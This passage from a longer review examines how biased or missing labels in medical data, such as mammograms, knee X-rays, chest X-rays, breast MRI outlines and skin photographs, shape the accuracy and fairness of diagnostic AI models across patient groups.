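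Faulty labels also push a model to use group information that it would otherwise ignore. When the labelling differs by group, knowing the group helps a model predict the label, so training leads the model to use it. Jones and colleagues froze their trained disease models and retrained only the last layer to predict the patient's group. The more group information the images contained, the more of it the models trained on faulty labels had encoded. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant pattern of this kind. Parikh and colleagues found a similar effect with photographs of faces when they shrank the outlines drawn around women's faces but not men's. As the share of women's outlines that were shrunk rose from none to all, the distance between the model's average internal representations of women and men grew from 7.5 to 19.0.

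### Mammograms and the choice of cut-off

A later experiment compared separable and inseparable groups within a single collection of images. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to sort about 192,000 mammograms into dense and less dense breast tissue. Radiologists grade density from A to D, and the study counted C and D as dense. The researchers grouped the images by scanner maker, with 89 percent from Hologic, 8 percent from GE and 3 percent from Fujifilm. A model could identify the maker perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The researchers also divided the images at random into three groups, which no model could tell apart.

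In each run they took 30 percent of the grade C patients in one group and relabelled their images as less dense. To turn a model's scores into decisions, they chose the cut-off at which 10 percent of the less dense images in a separate validation set would be wrongly flagged. They chose the cut-off twice, once with correct validation labels and once with labels with the same fault as the training data. The table gives recall in the mislabelled group, always measured against the correct labels.

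| Mislabelled group | No faulty labels | Faulty training labels, cut-off set on correct labels | Faulty training labels, cut-off set on faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random third | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

The figures in the middle column are strong evidence that separability matters. Mislabelling the Fujifilm group changed only about 700 labels (0.4 percent of the total), yet the group's recall fell by 17 points. Mislabelling a random third changed about thirteen times as many labels and did almost no harm, so the number of wrong labels can't explain the difference. The model could associate the faulty labelling with Fujifilm images, whereas with random groups the wrong labels were diluted among correct ones.

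Hologic images are just as recognisable, but their recall barely fell when the cut-off came from correct labels. Mislabelling lowered the scores of dense Hologic images, but Hologic supplied most of the validation set, so the cut-off probably fell too. Fujifilm and GE images did not benefit in this way, because they were classified using the same cut-off, which suited Hologic images.

With faulty validation labels, Hologic's recall fell to 0.518, and the size of the data set explains much of this drop. Relabelling 30 percent of Hologic's grade C images adds about 23,000 dense images to the roughly 96,000 that really are less dense. A limit of 10 percent allows the model to flag about 12,000 of these 119,000 images. If the model ranks dense images correctly, the mislabelled ones score high enough to exceed this limit, so the cut-off has to rise until it excludes about half of them. The model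 can't distinguish them from correctly labelled grade C images, so it misses about half of those as well.

A random third showed the same effect on a smaller scale. Recall fell to about 0.83 in all three random groups, including the two with correct labels, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the problem.

Stanley and colleagues assumed that the radiologists' original grades were right and tested only one rate of mislabelling. A scanner's maker is also easier to recognise than many social groups, so the losses for Fujifilm and GE show what can happen when groups are extremely easy to tell apart.

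### Wrong labels compared with missing cases

If a model performs poorly for a minority, a hospital might respond by collecting more cases from that minority. Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, which compared under-representation with label bias, suggest that this can help less than hoped if the new labels have the same fault. The table gives the gap in recall between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups in four of their comparisons.

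| Prediction and groups | Separability | Original data | Disadvantaged group absent | 20% of its positives flipped | All its positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays, men and women | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| High income, men and women | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

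Flipping all of a group's positive labels is an extreme test, because the training data then indicates that nobody in the group is ever positive. The 20 percent column is more realistic, and there the gap in chest X-rays was larger than when the training data contained no women. In most of the study's eight comparisons, leaving the disadvantaged group out gave a smaller gap than including it with 20 percent of its positive labels flipped, although several of these differences were within the variation between runs.

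Separability mattered again, as flipped labels widened the gap less when Ceccon and colleagues removed the features that best revealed a person's group. But the gap can be narrow even when the harm is large. In the employment data, where groups were hard to tell apart, flipping the disadvantaged group's labels lowered recall in both groups, which kept the gap narrow.

Leaving a group out does little damage if the condition looks the same in everyone. In the worked example, a model trained only on group A would learn that sign M means illness, and it would identify every ill person in group B who shows M. But it would not learn to connect sign F with illness, because F would not appear in its training data. The finding that absence matters less than mislabelling therefore depends on how similar the groups are. When a disease takes a different form in one group, a model needs correctly labelled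 cases from that group.

### When the records miss a particular kind of case

The experiments above all mislabeled a random selection of a group's positive cases, though the mammogram study drew only from grade C. They correspond to the parts of the worked example in which everyone shows sign M. None of them tests a criterion that misses one form of a disease altogether.

This is a common limitation. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) states the usual assumption as a formula, which in the notation used here is

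P(Y | Z, A, X) = P(Y | Z, A)

Among ill people in the same group, the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on how the illness looks. In 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* described label errors concentrated in minority subgroups, at rates of up to 60 percent, as a problem that earlier work had overlooked. That setting specifies which subgroups have the errors, but it doesn't single out one form of a condition.

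Some researchers make label errors depend on the input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) creates them by damaging the inputs, such as by blurring an image or covering part of it. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) ranks one group's negative cases by a model's score and relabels the highest-scoring ones as positive. In a simulation by Chang and Wiens, people's characteristics determined who got a test, and everyone without a test counted as healthy. A model trained on those labels had a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.815 for one trained only on tested people. The inputs therefore contained enough information for much better predictions than the first model made.

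Such experiments are scarce partly because researchers need a second measurement that doesn't depend on the criterion they are imitating. If the criterion misses one form of a disease, they must know which patients have that form, and records based on the criterion don't identify those patients.

UK Biobank, a British research project, has such measurements because it tested its volunteers' blood when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor saw a need. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. The records contained no sign of the condition for 19 percent of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 32 percent of those with poor kidney function and 62 percent of those with anaemia. These omissions followed a strong pattern. Jeong and colleagues used other information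 in the records to predict who would have a diagnosis. Among people with blood sugar in the diabetic range, the share who had one rose from 20 percent in the lowest tenth of predictions to 98 percent in the highest.

One set of models then learned from recorded diagnoses and another from the blood tests. Each model selected 10 percent of the people without a diagnosis for testing. The models trained on diagnoses found 26 percent fewer people with diabetic blood sugar, 23 percent fewer with poor kidney function and 29 percent fewer with anaemia. The two sets of models also learned from different people, since only the second was limited to participants without a diagnosis. A stricter comparison kept the participants the same and added the positive blood tests to the recorded diagnoses. In that comparison, the models trained on diagnoses alone found 8 to 20 percent fewer.

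The difference between the two sets of models widened under a stricter definition of the disease. For more severe anaemia, the models trained on diagnoses found 48 percent fewer cases than the other set. If the missing cases had been borderline ones that doctors had sensibly left alone, the difference should have narrowed.

Using recorded diagnoses as labels lowered recall more for some groups than for others. For diabetes, recall among non-white participants was 32 percent with recorded diagnoses and 89 percent with blood tests, while recall among white participants did not change. For anaemia, switching to blood tests raised recall among men from 12 to 23 percent. Non-white people with anaemia were more likely than white people with anaemia to have a recorded diagnosis, so the records did not always miss minorities more often.

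The model trained on blood tests did better for diabetes, but it selected 74 percent of the non-white participants without a diagnosis, and only about 3 percent of those it selected had blood sugar in the diabetic range. The blood test's errors may also differ by group. The test measures HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, and Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that South Asian and Black people can have higher HbA1c than white people with the same blood sugar.

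## Does the standard knee X-ray grade miss causes of pain in Black patients?

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray, on a five-point scale that Kellgren and Lawrence published in 1957. In osteoarthritis, the cartilage that cushions a joint breaks down and the bone around it changes. *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* lists what each grade requires. Grade 0 is a normal knee, and grade 1 is a doubtful case. Grade 2 needs clear osteophytes, which are bony outgrowths at the edge of the joint. Grade 3 also needs definite narrowing of the gap between the bones, and grade 4 means severe narrowing with hardened and deformed bone. The World Health Organization recognised the scale as the standard in 1961. It still helps decide who is eligible for treatment and who can join a clinical trial, according to the Radiological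 Society of North America's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* (2025).

Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale in white British populations. They tested it by having two observers grade 510 X-rays of eight joints from 85 people aged 55 to 64, according to Orthobullets, a reference site for orthopaedic surgeons. The observers' grades for the knee had a correlation of 0.83, the highest of any joint. This is good evidence that two doctors can apply the scale in the same way, but not that the scale covers every kind of damage that hurts. A later paper, *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis*, notes that the scale leaves out the joint behind the kneecap, and that agreement between doctors has often been lower than in the original study.

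In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same X-ray grade. One explanation is that factors outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, make the same injury hurt more. The other is that Black patients more often have painful damage that the grade doesn't count. If so, the grade fails in the same way as the old troponin cut-off. The answer affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy act on the knee and psychological support doesn't.

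### A network trained on pain

In 2021 Emma Pierson and four co-authors tried to separate these explanations by changing the label. They used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that X-rayed volunteers aged 45 to 79 at five sites and asked them how much each knee hurt during everyday movements. The answers give each knee a pain score from 0 to 100. Pierson's team trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray alone. They also trained the network to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image.

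The data covered 4,172 patients. The team trained the network on 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16 percent, or about 200 people, were Black. In the test group, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. To see how much of this gap a measure of severity could explain, the team fitted the equation

pain = *a* + *b* × (patient is Black) + *c* × severity

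*b* is the difference in pain between Black patients and other patients whose knees score the same on that measure. The table gives the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure of severity | Racial gap remaining | Share of gap explained | Share of all variation in pain explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – | – |
| Kellgren–Lawrence grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3–16%) | 0.10 |
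| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% (33–56%) | 0.16 |

Both measures predict an individual's pain poorly, as the last column shows. Even the network leaves 84 percent of the variation unexplained. A measure can still account for much of the difference between two group averages, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. But the network also left more than half of the racial gap unexplained, so causes outside the knee could account for much of that gap.

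Pierson's team also found smaller improvements for other disadvantaged groups. The network's score explained 32 percent of the gap in pain between patients with lower and higher incomes, compared with 16 percent for the grade. The score explained 30 percent of the gap between patients with and without a college degree, compared with 8 percent for the grade.

### From the image to the knee

Pierson's team concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from features of the knee that standard grades miss. The network's only input was an X-ray, yet its score predicted pain better than the grade did and explained more of the racial gap, so the X-ray must contain information about pain that the grade leaves out. Concluding that this information is about damage also requires assuming that the network didn't predict pain from signs of what kind of person the knee belonged to. Grote and Keeling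 (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that Pierson's team assumed a cause inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. The team did acknowledge that it couldn't say which features the network used.

A group at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, has published work on both sides of this question. For *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (2023), Hill, Byrum and colleagues trained their own network to predict pain from the same collection of X-rays. They cropped each image to a 140-millimetre square around a single knee to remove marks that might identify the clinic. The network still explained 14% of the variation in pain, nearly as much as Pierson's, which suggests that marks near the edge of the image contributed little to Pierson's result. Among knees with grade 0, it identified 404 of the 710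 painful ones, although that count doesn't include painless knees that it wrongly flagged. Hill and colleagues did not compare racial groups.

The next year, Hill and two colleagues showed how misleading such predictions can be. According to Witherspoon (2025), in *Beer, beans, and medicine*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from the same collection to train networks to predict who avoided beer and who avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, though nobody thinks a knee shows whether a person likes beans. NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) reports that the networks relied on signs of race, sex, the city where the patient was X-rayed and the model of X-ray machine, which researchers call shortcut learning.

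When the team blocked one shortcut, the network tended to learn another, and Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts as only marginally successful. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) used the same collection to train a network that identified the clinic where an X-ray was taken, with over 95 percent accuracy. Patients and their outcomes differed between clinics, so recognising the clinic could help a network predict an outcome without any information about the disease. Race could serve as a shortcut too, since networks can recognise it in chest X-rays and other scans, as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes.

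These experiments show that accurately predicting something from a knee X-ray doesn't prove that its cause is in the knee. They don't show that Pierson's network took a shortcut. Knee damage does cause pain, so a network trained to predict pain can use signs of that damage, while one trained to predict bean eating can use only shortcuts. The Dartmouth authors also caution, in a passage quoted by Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, that a network's ability to learn a cue doesn't prove that it uses the cue in another task.

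### What the original checks exclude

Pierson's team anticipated the objection and ran several checks. A little algebra helps in judging them. In a regression like the one above, the part of the racial gap that a score explains is exactly

*c* × (difference in average score between Black and other patients)

For the network, this product is 10.6 − 6.1 = 4.5 points. The first factor, *c*, measures how well the score tracks pain among patients of the same race. If the network used race as a shortcut, that would mostly affect the second factor.

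Suppose a network detects a real sign of damage that is equally common in both groups, but also predicts five points more pain whenever an X-ray looks like a Black patient's. Its score would track pain within each group because of the real sign. The score would also explain about five points of the racial gap, even though knee damage explained none of it.

As their main check for race, the team adjusted for race, income and education, and the score still predicted pain. One extra point of predicted pain went with 0.94 points of reported pain before the adjustment and 0.83 after it. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and educational group. These results rule out a network that only recognises race or class. But the imaginary network would pass both tests, so the tests don't show how much of the 43 percent comes from damage.

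The check for clinics is more convincing. The team trained the network on four of the five clinics, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each clinic. On average, the network's score explained 31 percent of the racial gap in pain at the clinic left out of training, compared with 7 percent for the grade. The network can't have learned how much pain patients report at a clinic that wasn't in its training data, and location can't explain why some patients at the same clinic hurt more than others. The test doesn't rule out that the network used race as a shortcut, because any bodily features that reveal race would be visible at every clinic.

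The team also checked whether the network relied on image artefacts by covering small areas of an X-ray and recording how much the prediction changed. In the published example, the network relied mainly on the joint and the area around it, not on marks at the edge. This makes it less likely that the network used an artefact, but signs of age, sex or race could appear in the same bones as signs of arthritis.

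When the team adjusted for the grade and the 18 other recorded features, the network's score predicted pain as well as before, which suggests that the network had found something new. But radiologists had scored most of those features only in patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee, and the team entered zeros for everyone else. So in patients with milder disease, the network may have picked up familiar features that nobody had recorded.

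The other result comes from the 22 percent of observations that included an MRI scan, which shows cartilage and other soft tissue that an X-ray can't. Radiologists' MRI scores explained 14 percent of the variation in pain but only 2 percent of the racial gap. The network's score, from the X-rays, explained 20 percent of the variation and 52 percent of the gap. Pierson's team took this as evidence that the standard MRI score misses the same causes of pain as the X-ray grade. The result also fits the sceptical view, because the MRI scores captured damage that predicts pain in general but accounts for very little of the racial difference.

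Patients with worse scores were more likely to have a higher grade later, even after adjustment for their starting grade, which supports the view that the score reflects real damage. The grade measures bone and joint space, so the score probably contains some information about early structural changes. But the effect was small, at 0.07 standard deviations of grade for each standard deviation of score.

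### Training without Black patients

The most useful evidence about race may be an experiment that the team ran for another purpose. They retrained the network without any Black patients in the training data, and compared it with five networks trained on data sets of the same size that kept the Black patients and left out a random selection of others. The network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, and the other five explained 4.9 times as much on average.

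The team concluded that a diverse training set helps a network find causes of pain in underserved patients. We would expect this if some painful damage, like sign F in the worked example, appears mainly in Black patients' knees. But a network also needs Black patients in its training data to learn that Black patients report more pain. We would expect the drop from 4.9 to 2.3 under either explanation, so it doesn't show which is right.

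The 2.3, about a fifth of the racial gap, is more informative because the network can't have reached it by learning that Black patients report more pain. The network could still have used indirect cues, such as signs of body weight, that predict pain among white patients and are more common among Black patients. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that the grade misses something in the knee that contributes to the gap. There is weaker evidence that the grade misses as much as the 43 percent implies.

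### Who would qualify for a new knee

Pierson's team also simulated using the network's score to choose candidates for knee replacement. At first, a knee qualified if it was severely painful and had a grade of at least 3. The team then replaced the grade with the network's score, setting the cut-off so that the same total number of knees counted as severely arthritic. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11 to 22 percent, and the share that were severely painful but didn't qualify fell from 51 to 40 percent.

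In practice, surgeons also consider a patient's health and wishes, and formal guidelines require only some visible damage. The simulation also doesn't test whether the additional patients would benefit. If the score reflects damage, the grade may be keeping people from an operation that would relieve their pain. If it partly reflects race or hardship, the new rule would send some people for major surgery on a joint that isn't the main source of their pain. A trial that randomly offered surgery to some patients with high scores and low grades would test this more directly than further analysis of the same X-rays.

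### Other tools and other patients

Software now often assigns the grade. Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases*, tested a commercial tool on 8,273 patients from six years of routine care in Denmark. They flipped each X-ray so that a left knee looked like a right knee, which shouldn't affect the grade because the damage is the same. The tool graded the two versions differently in 13.6 percent of cases. They found no evidence of bias by age or sex, and in a separate set of 50 patients the tool was about as accurate as senior radiologists.

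This is some evidence that the tool applies the grade evenly to men and women. It has little bearing on Pierson's question of whether the grade itself misses causes of pain in Black patients, because a tool that copies radiologists' grades will also miss any causes that the grade misses.

*Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, found that 32 of 33 studies had trained their models on a single group of volunteers, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues, in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, trained several new pain models on X-rays of 17,157 patients from a newer collection, gathered during ordinary hospital care at Emory University in Atlanta. The models' predictions were typically off by about 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, with only minor differences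 between racial groups. The study didn't test Pierson's network or measure how much of any racial gap in pain the new models could explain.

Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, also found a mismatch between X-ray grade and pain among patients at Emory. They sorted 20,030 patients into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. Patients in one group had moderate grades but an average pain score of 8 out of 10. Black patients made up 54 percent of this group, compared with 39 percent of the whole sample and 29 percent of the group with the most visible damage. After adjustment for grade, pain and other factors, white patients later had a knee replaced at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients. The records lacked income, insurance and patients' preferences, any of which could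 contribute to the difference.

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues compare the high-pain group to patients whose nervous systems amplify pain, and suggest that such patients may need treatment for the amplification instead of repeated treatment of the joint. In Pierson's simulation, more of them would be offered surgery. The Emory analysis can't settle the disagreement, because it used only the grade from each X-ray and would miss any damage that the grade omits. But the Emory X-rays and the code for Pierson's network are public, so researchers could test whether the network explains a similar share of the racial gap in the Emory patients.

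## What do studies of other medical images show?

Doctors graded each knee X-ray by looking at it. The largest public collections of chest X-rays hold hundreds of thousands of images, too many for doctors to label again, so researchers use software to extract labels from the reports radiologists wrote during the patients' care. A label can be wrong because the radiologist missed a disease or because the software misread the report.

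### Labels from written reports

CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital, came with software that applies hand-written rules to a radiologist's report and marks which of 14 findings are present. MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, uses the same software. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports that the software often mishandles negation. One MIMIC-CXR patient with a fever needed an X-ray to check for pneumonia. The radiologist saw no sign of it, but the software labelled the patient as having pneumonia. The software can also miss disease, because a report of "no change from previous" can produce the label "No Finding" even if the previous X-ray showed disease, according to *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023).

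"No Finding" is supposed to mean that the X-ray shows no disease. One measure of the label's accuracy is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of "No Finding" labels that are right, with recall, the share of disease-free cases that receive the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier comparisons with radiologists' labels, in which "No Finding" had an F1 of 54.3 percent on MIMIC-CXR and 76.9 percent on CheXpert. If precision and recall were equal on MIMIC-CXR, nearly half of its "No Finding" labels would be wrong.

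Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the labels against the images, using 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. Both radiologists agreed with fewer than 60 percent of the labels overall. They accepted 75 to 85 percent of the "No Finding" labels but only 15 to 45 percent of the pneumonia labels. The overall figure is not an error rate for the collections, because the sample gave rare and common labels equal weight, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Still, most of the errors seem to come from the software. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist on 64 of them.

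Errors this common are a problem for any model, but they are not yet evidence of label bias.

### The underdiagnosis dispute

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment in chest X-ray models comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained models on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on a third collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three together, 707,626 images in total. Their measure of underdiagnosis was

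P(model predicts "No Finding" | label records a disease, group)

In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert, but in the NIH collection the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. An earlier paper, *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), had found lower recall for women than for men on 10 of 13 labels in MIMIC-CXR.

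The models flagged healthy people as ill less often in the groups they underdiagnosed more. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because noise alone would have raised both kinds of error. They suspected that doctors underdiagnose the same groups, so that the labels already contain the bias and the models amplify it.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that this design can't separate a biased model from biased data. One reason is that groups differ in how often they are ill. Among women under 40 in CheXpert, 14 to 21 percent have the label "No Finding", depending on race, compared with 7 to 9 percent of women over 40. If a model can detect that a patient is young, it will give that patient a higher probability of "No Finding". The 2021 study used a single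 cut-off for everyone, so the models would clear more young patients, both ill and healthy. Underdiagnosis would rise, and fewer healthy patients would be wrongly labelled ill, even if every training label were correct. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also called for the analysis to account for such differences between groups.

The other reason is that the test labels share any fault in the training labels, because the researchers split each collection at random into training and test sets. Suppose doctors overlooked the disease in 20 of 100 ill Black patients. A model that misses the same 20 will seem perfect, while one that finds all 100 will seem to make 20 mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such a test could show gaps between groups for a fair model and none for an unfair one.

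This is correct, but a fair model would not produce the gaps that the study reported. The 20 overlooked patients have the label "No Finding", so a model that identified them would seem to find too much disease in Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that the models found too little. The gaps fit better with differences between the groups in age and rates of disease, or with models that learned biased labels.

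The 2021 paper already addresses the point about disease rates. If a hospital used such a model to decide who sees a doctor first, an ill patient whom the model cleared would wait longer, however rare the disease is in that patient's group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore want equal underdiagnosis rates whatever the prevalence. This is a good reason to measure the gap, but it doesn't help to find the cause. The cause matters because a new cut-off can correct for a difference in prevalence, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues think that biased labels probably require doctors to label the images again.

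Later results suggest that disease prevalence and age explain part of the gap. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports that the gaps on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR shrank but did not disappear when the researchers resampled the test patients to even out differences in race, age and disease rates. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 study, found that at a fixed cut-off their model wrongly cleared more Black patients than white patients. But the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, did not differ significantly between the two groups, and neither did the match between predicted probabilities and labels. The gap therefore depended on where the cut-off fell. Since these measures also rely on the extracted labels, they can't rule out bias in those labels.

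Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) applied the same measure to a model trained on images and text together. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The objection about prevalence applies to this comparison too.

### A radiologist rereads the reports

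Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether the software's errors differ between groups. A radiologist reread 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports labeled "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group, without seeing the X-rays or any other information about the patients. Only 64.1 percent of the reports described no disease. This share did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or the two combined. It did differ by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The models were also least accurate for the oldest patients, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that worse labels may be partly responsible.

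The age difference could arise even if the software reads older patients' reports as accurately as younger patients'. Suppose that, at every age, it correctly labels 90 percent of healthy patients "No Finding" and wrongly gives the same label to 10 percent of ill patients. In a group where half the patients are healthy, 90 percent of the "No Finding" labels will be right. In a group where only a tenth are healthy, 50 percent will be. Older patients are less often healthy, so their "No Finding" labels would be less reliable. Such software would pass Mhasawade and colleagues' test for label bias.

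Extraction errors are also unlikely to explain the underdiagnosis found in 2021, because the rereading found them about equally common in women and men and across ethnic groups. Younger patients, who had high rates of underdiagnosis, had the most accurate labels. But a radiologist who sees only the report can't notice a disease that the first radiologist overlooked. Nobody in this dispute has tested the original suspicion that radiologists overlook more disease in some groups.

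Researchers can use hospital outcomes to check the labels without relying on the reports. Zhang and colleagues linked the X-rays to records of who died in hospital and how long patients stayed. Among patients with the same predicted probability of "No Finding", those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died more often and stayed longer. This could mean the label misses more illness in this group, but patients die or stay in hospital for many reasons besides chest disease. The researchers present the comparison as a proof of concept.

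### Does breast tissue explain the gap between women and men?

Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray, so some researchers proposed that women's images are harder to read. Weng and colleagues tested this on the NIH collection and CheXpert by cutting off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them remained.

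Researchers trained models on chest X-ray data sets with no women, half women or only women. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, models tested on the NIH collection did better on men even when trained only on images of women. In CheXpert, they did better on women. A difference in anatomy should favour the same sex in both collections, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

Weng and colleagues then tested the models trained on each collection with images from the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. This suggests that something about the NIH images or their labels produces the gaps, although the experiment doesn't identify what.

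Wrong labels are one possible explanation. Some patients in the NIH collection have up to 184 images. Weng and colleagues kept one image per patient, choosing one with a disease label if there was one. Their models did considerably better with these images than with randomly chosen ones, especially on the NIH collection. They interpret this as evidence that many "No Finding" labels are wrong. But their method also removes disease-free images of people who were ill at another time. These may be harder to distinguish from images of disease, so the improvement could partly come from an easier test.

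Having too few women in the training data doesn't explain the gap either. Rafferty and Rajan found higher average accuracy for men in all three collections that record sex, and they linked poor results to small groups. But in PadChest, a Spanish collection, women were 53 percent of the sample, and the AUC was still lower for women (0.913) than for men (0.958).

### Outlining tumours in younger women

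Models that outline breast tumours tend to do worse on younger patients. Younger women have denser breasts, which can hide a tumour's edge. That density could make the images harder for a model to outline, but it could also make the outlines people draw for training less accurate. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, tried to separate these explanations.

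They used MAMA-MIA, a collection of MRI scans from 1,506 breast cancer patients. Each scan has two outlines of the tumour, one by an expert and one by a model that had learned from other data. The researchers treated the expert outlines as the truth and measured agreement with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (volume inside both outlines) / (sum of the two volumes)

A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. The machine-made outlines were worse for younger patients, who had an accurate one (a score above 0.8) about 70 percent as often as older patients. Age explained just 1 percent of the variation in scores, so the groups differed on average but their scores overlapped a great deal.

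The team then trained several models, always with 349 patients from each of three age groups. The table compares the youngest group, aged up to 40, with the oldest, aged 55 and over.

| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for testing | Score, youngest | Score, oldest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Machine | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Expert, some machine-made for the youngest | Expert | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
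| Expert, some machine-made for the oldest | Expert | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Expert, equal numbers of hard cases | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Machine | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first row shows that a gap remains when experts draw all the outlines. Giving every age group the same number of hard cases barely changed the gap, so it does not exist merely because more of the younger patients are hard cases. Parikh and colleagues conclude that young women's tumours are harder to learn because they are a different kind of case. Their tumours were on average 66 percent larger than those of the oldest group, and more variable in size. This explanation, a presentation disparity, is plausible, but the team reached it by ruling out other explanations. They also defined "hard" largely by how well the machine-made outline had turned out, which is only a rough guide to how hard a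 scan is.

The experiments with mixed outlines are less conclusive. Parikh and colleagues report that replacing some expert outlines with machine-made ones had no meaningful effect, and take this as evidence that label quality doesn't drive the gap. But they replaced expert outlines only where the machine-made outline was already very close, so the labels hardly changed. Replacing outlines for the oldest group also widened the gap from 0.040 to 0.057. The paper treats an increase of about the same size, from testing on machine-made outlines, as substantial.

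The last row is the clearest evidence of harm from labels. When the model learned only from machine-made outlines, the gap grew by 66 percent. Scores fell by 0.051 for the youngest patients and 0.025 for the oldest. The patients and the test outlines stayed the same, so the change must come from the training labels or from chance. The paper reports that each gap is statistically significant, but it doesn't report whether the difference between the two gaps is.

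These errors came from a real labelling tool, whereas in the mammogram experiment researchers flipped the labels themselves. Developers increasingly use models to produce training labels because expert labelling is slow and expensive. If the labelling model performs worse for one group, a model trained on its labels can reproduce that difference and widen it.

### Skin lesions and biopsies

A biopsy can provide a skin cancer label that doesn't depend on how the lesion looks in a photograph. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published 656 photographs of lesions on light and dark skin, with a biopsy result for each. Dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye were less accurate on dark skin, and so were existing AI models. Doctors often label training photographs by eye, so those labels probably contain more errors for dark skin. This is an annotation disparity, and it may result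 from a presentation disparity.

The study doesn't show how much of the models' gap came from such errors, because training collections have also contained few photographs of dark skin. The gap closed when the team trained the models further on its own photographs, but these supplied both better labels and more examples of dark skin. Ceccon and colleagues' results on skin photographs suggest that label errors could matter a good deal.

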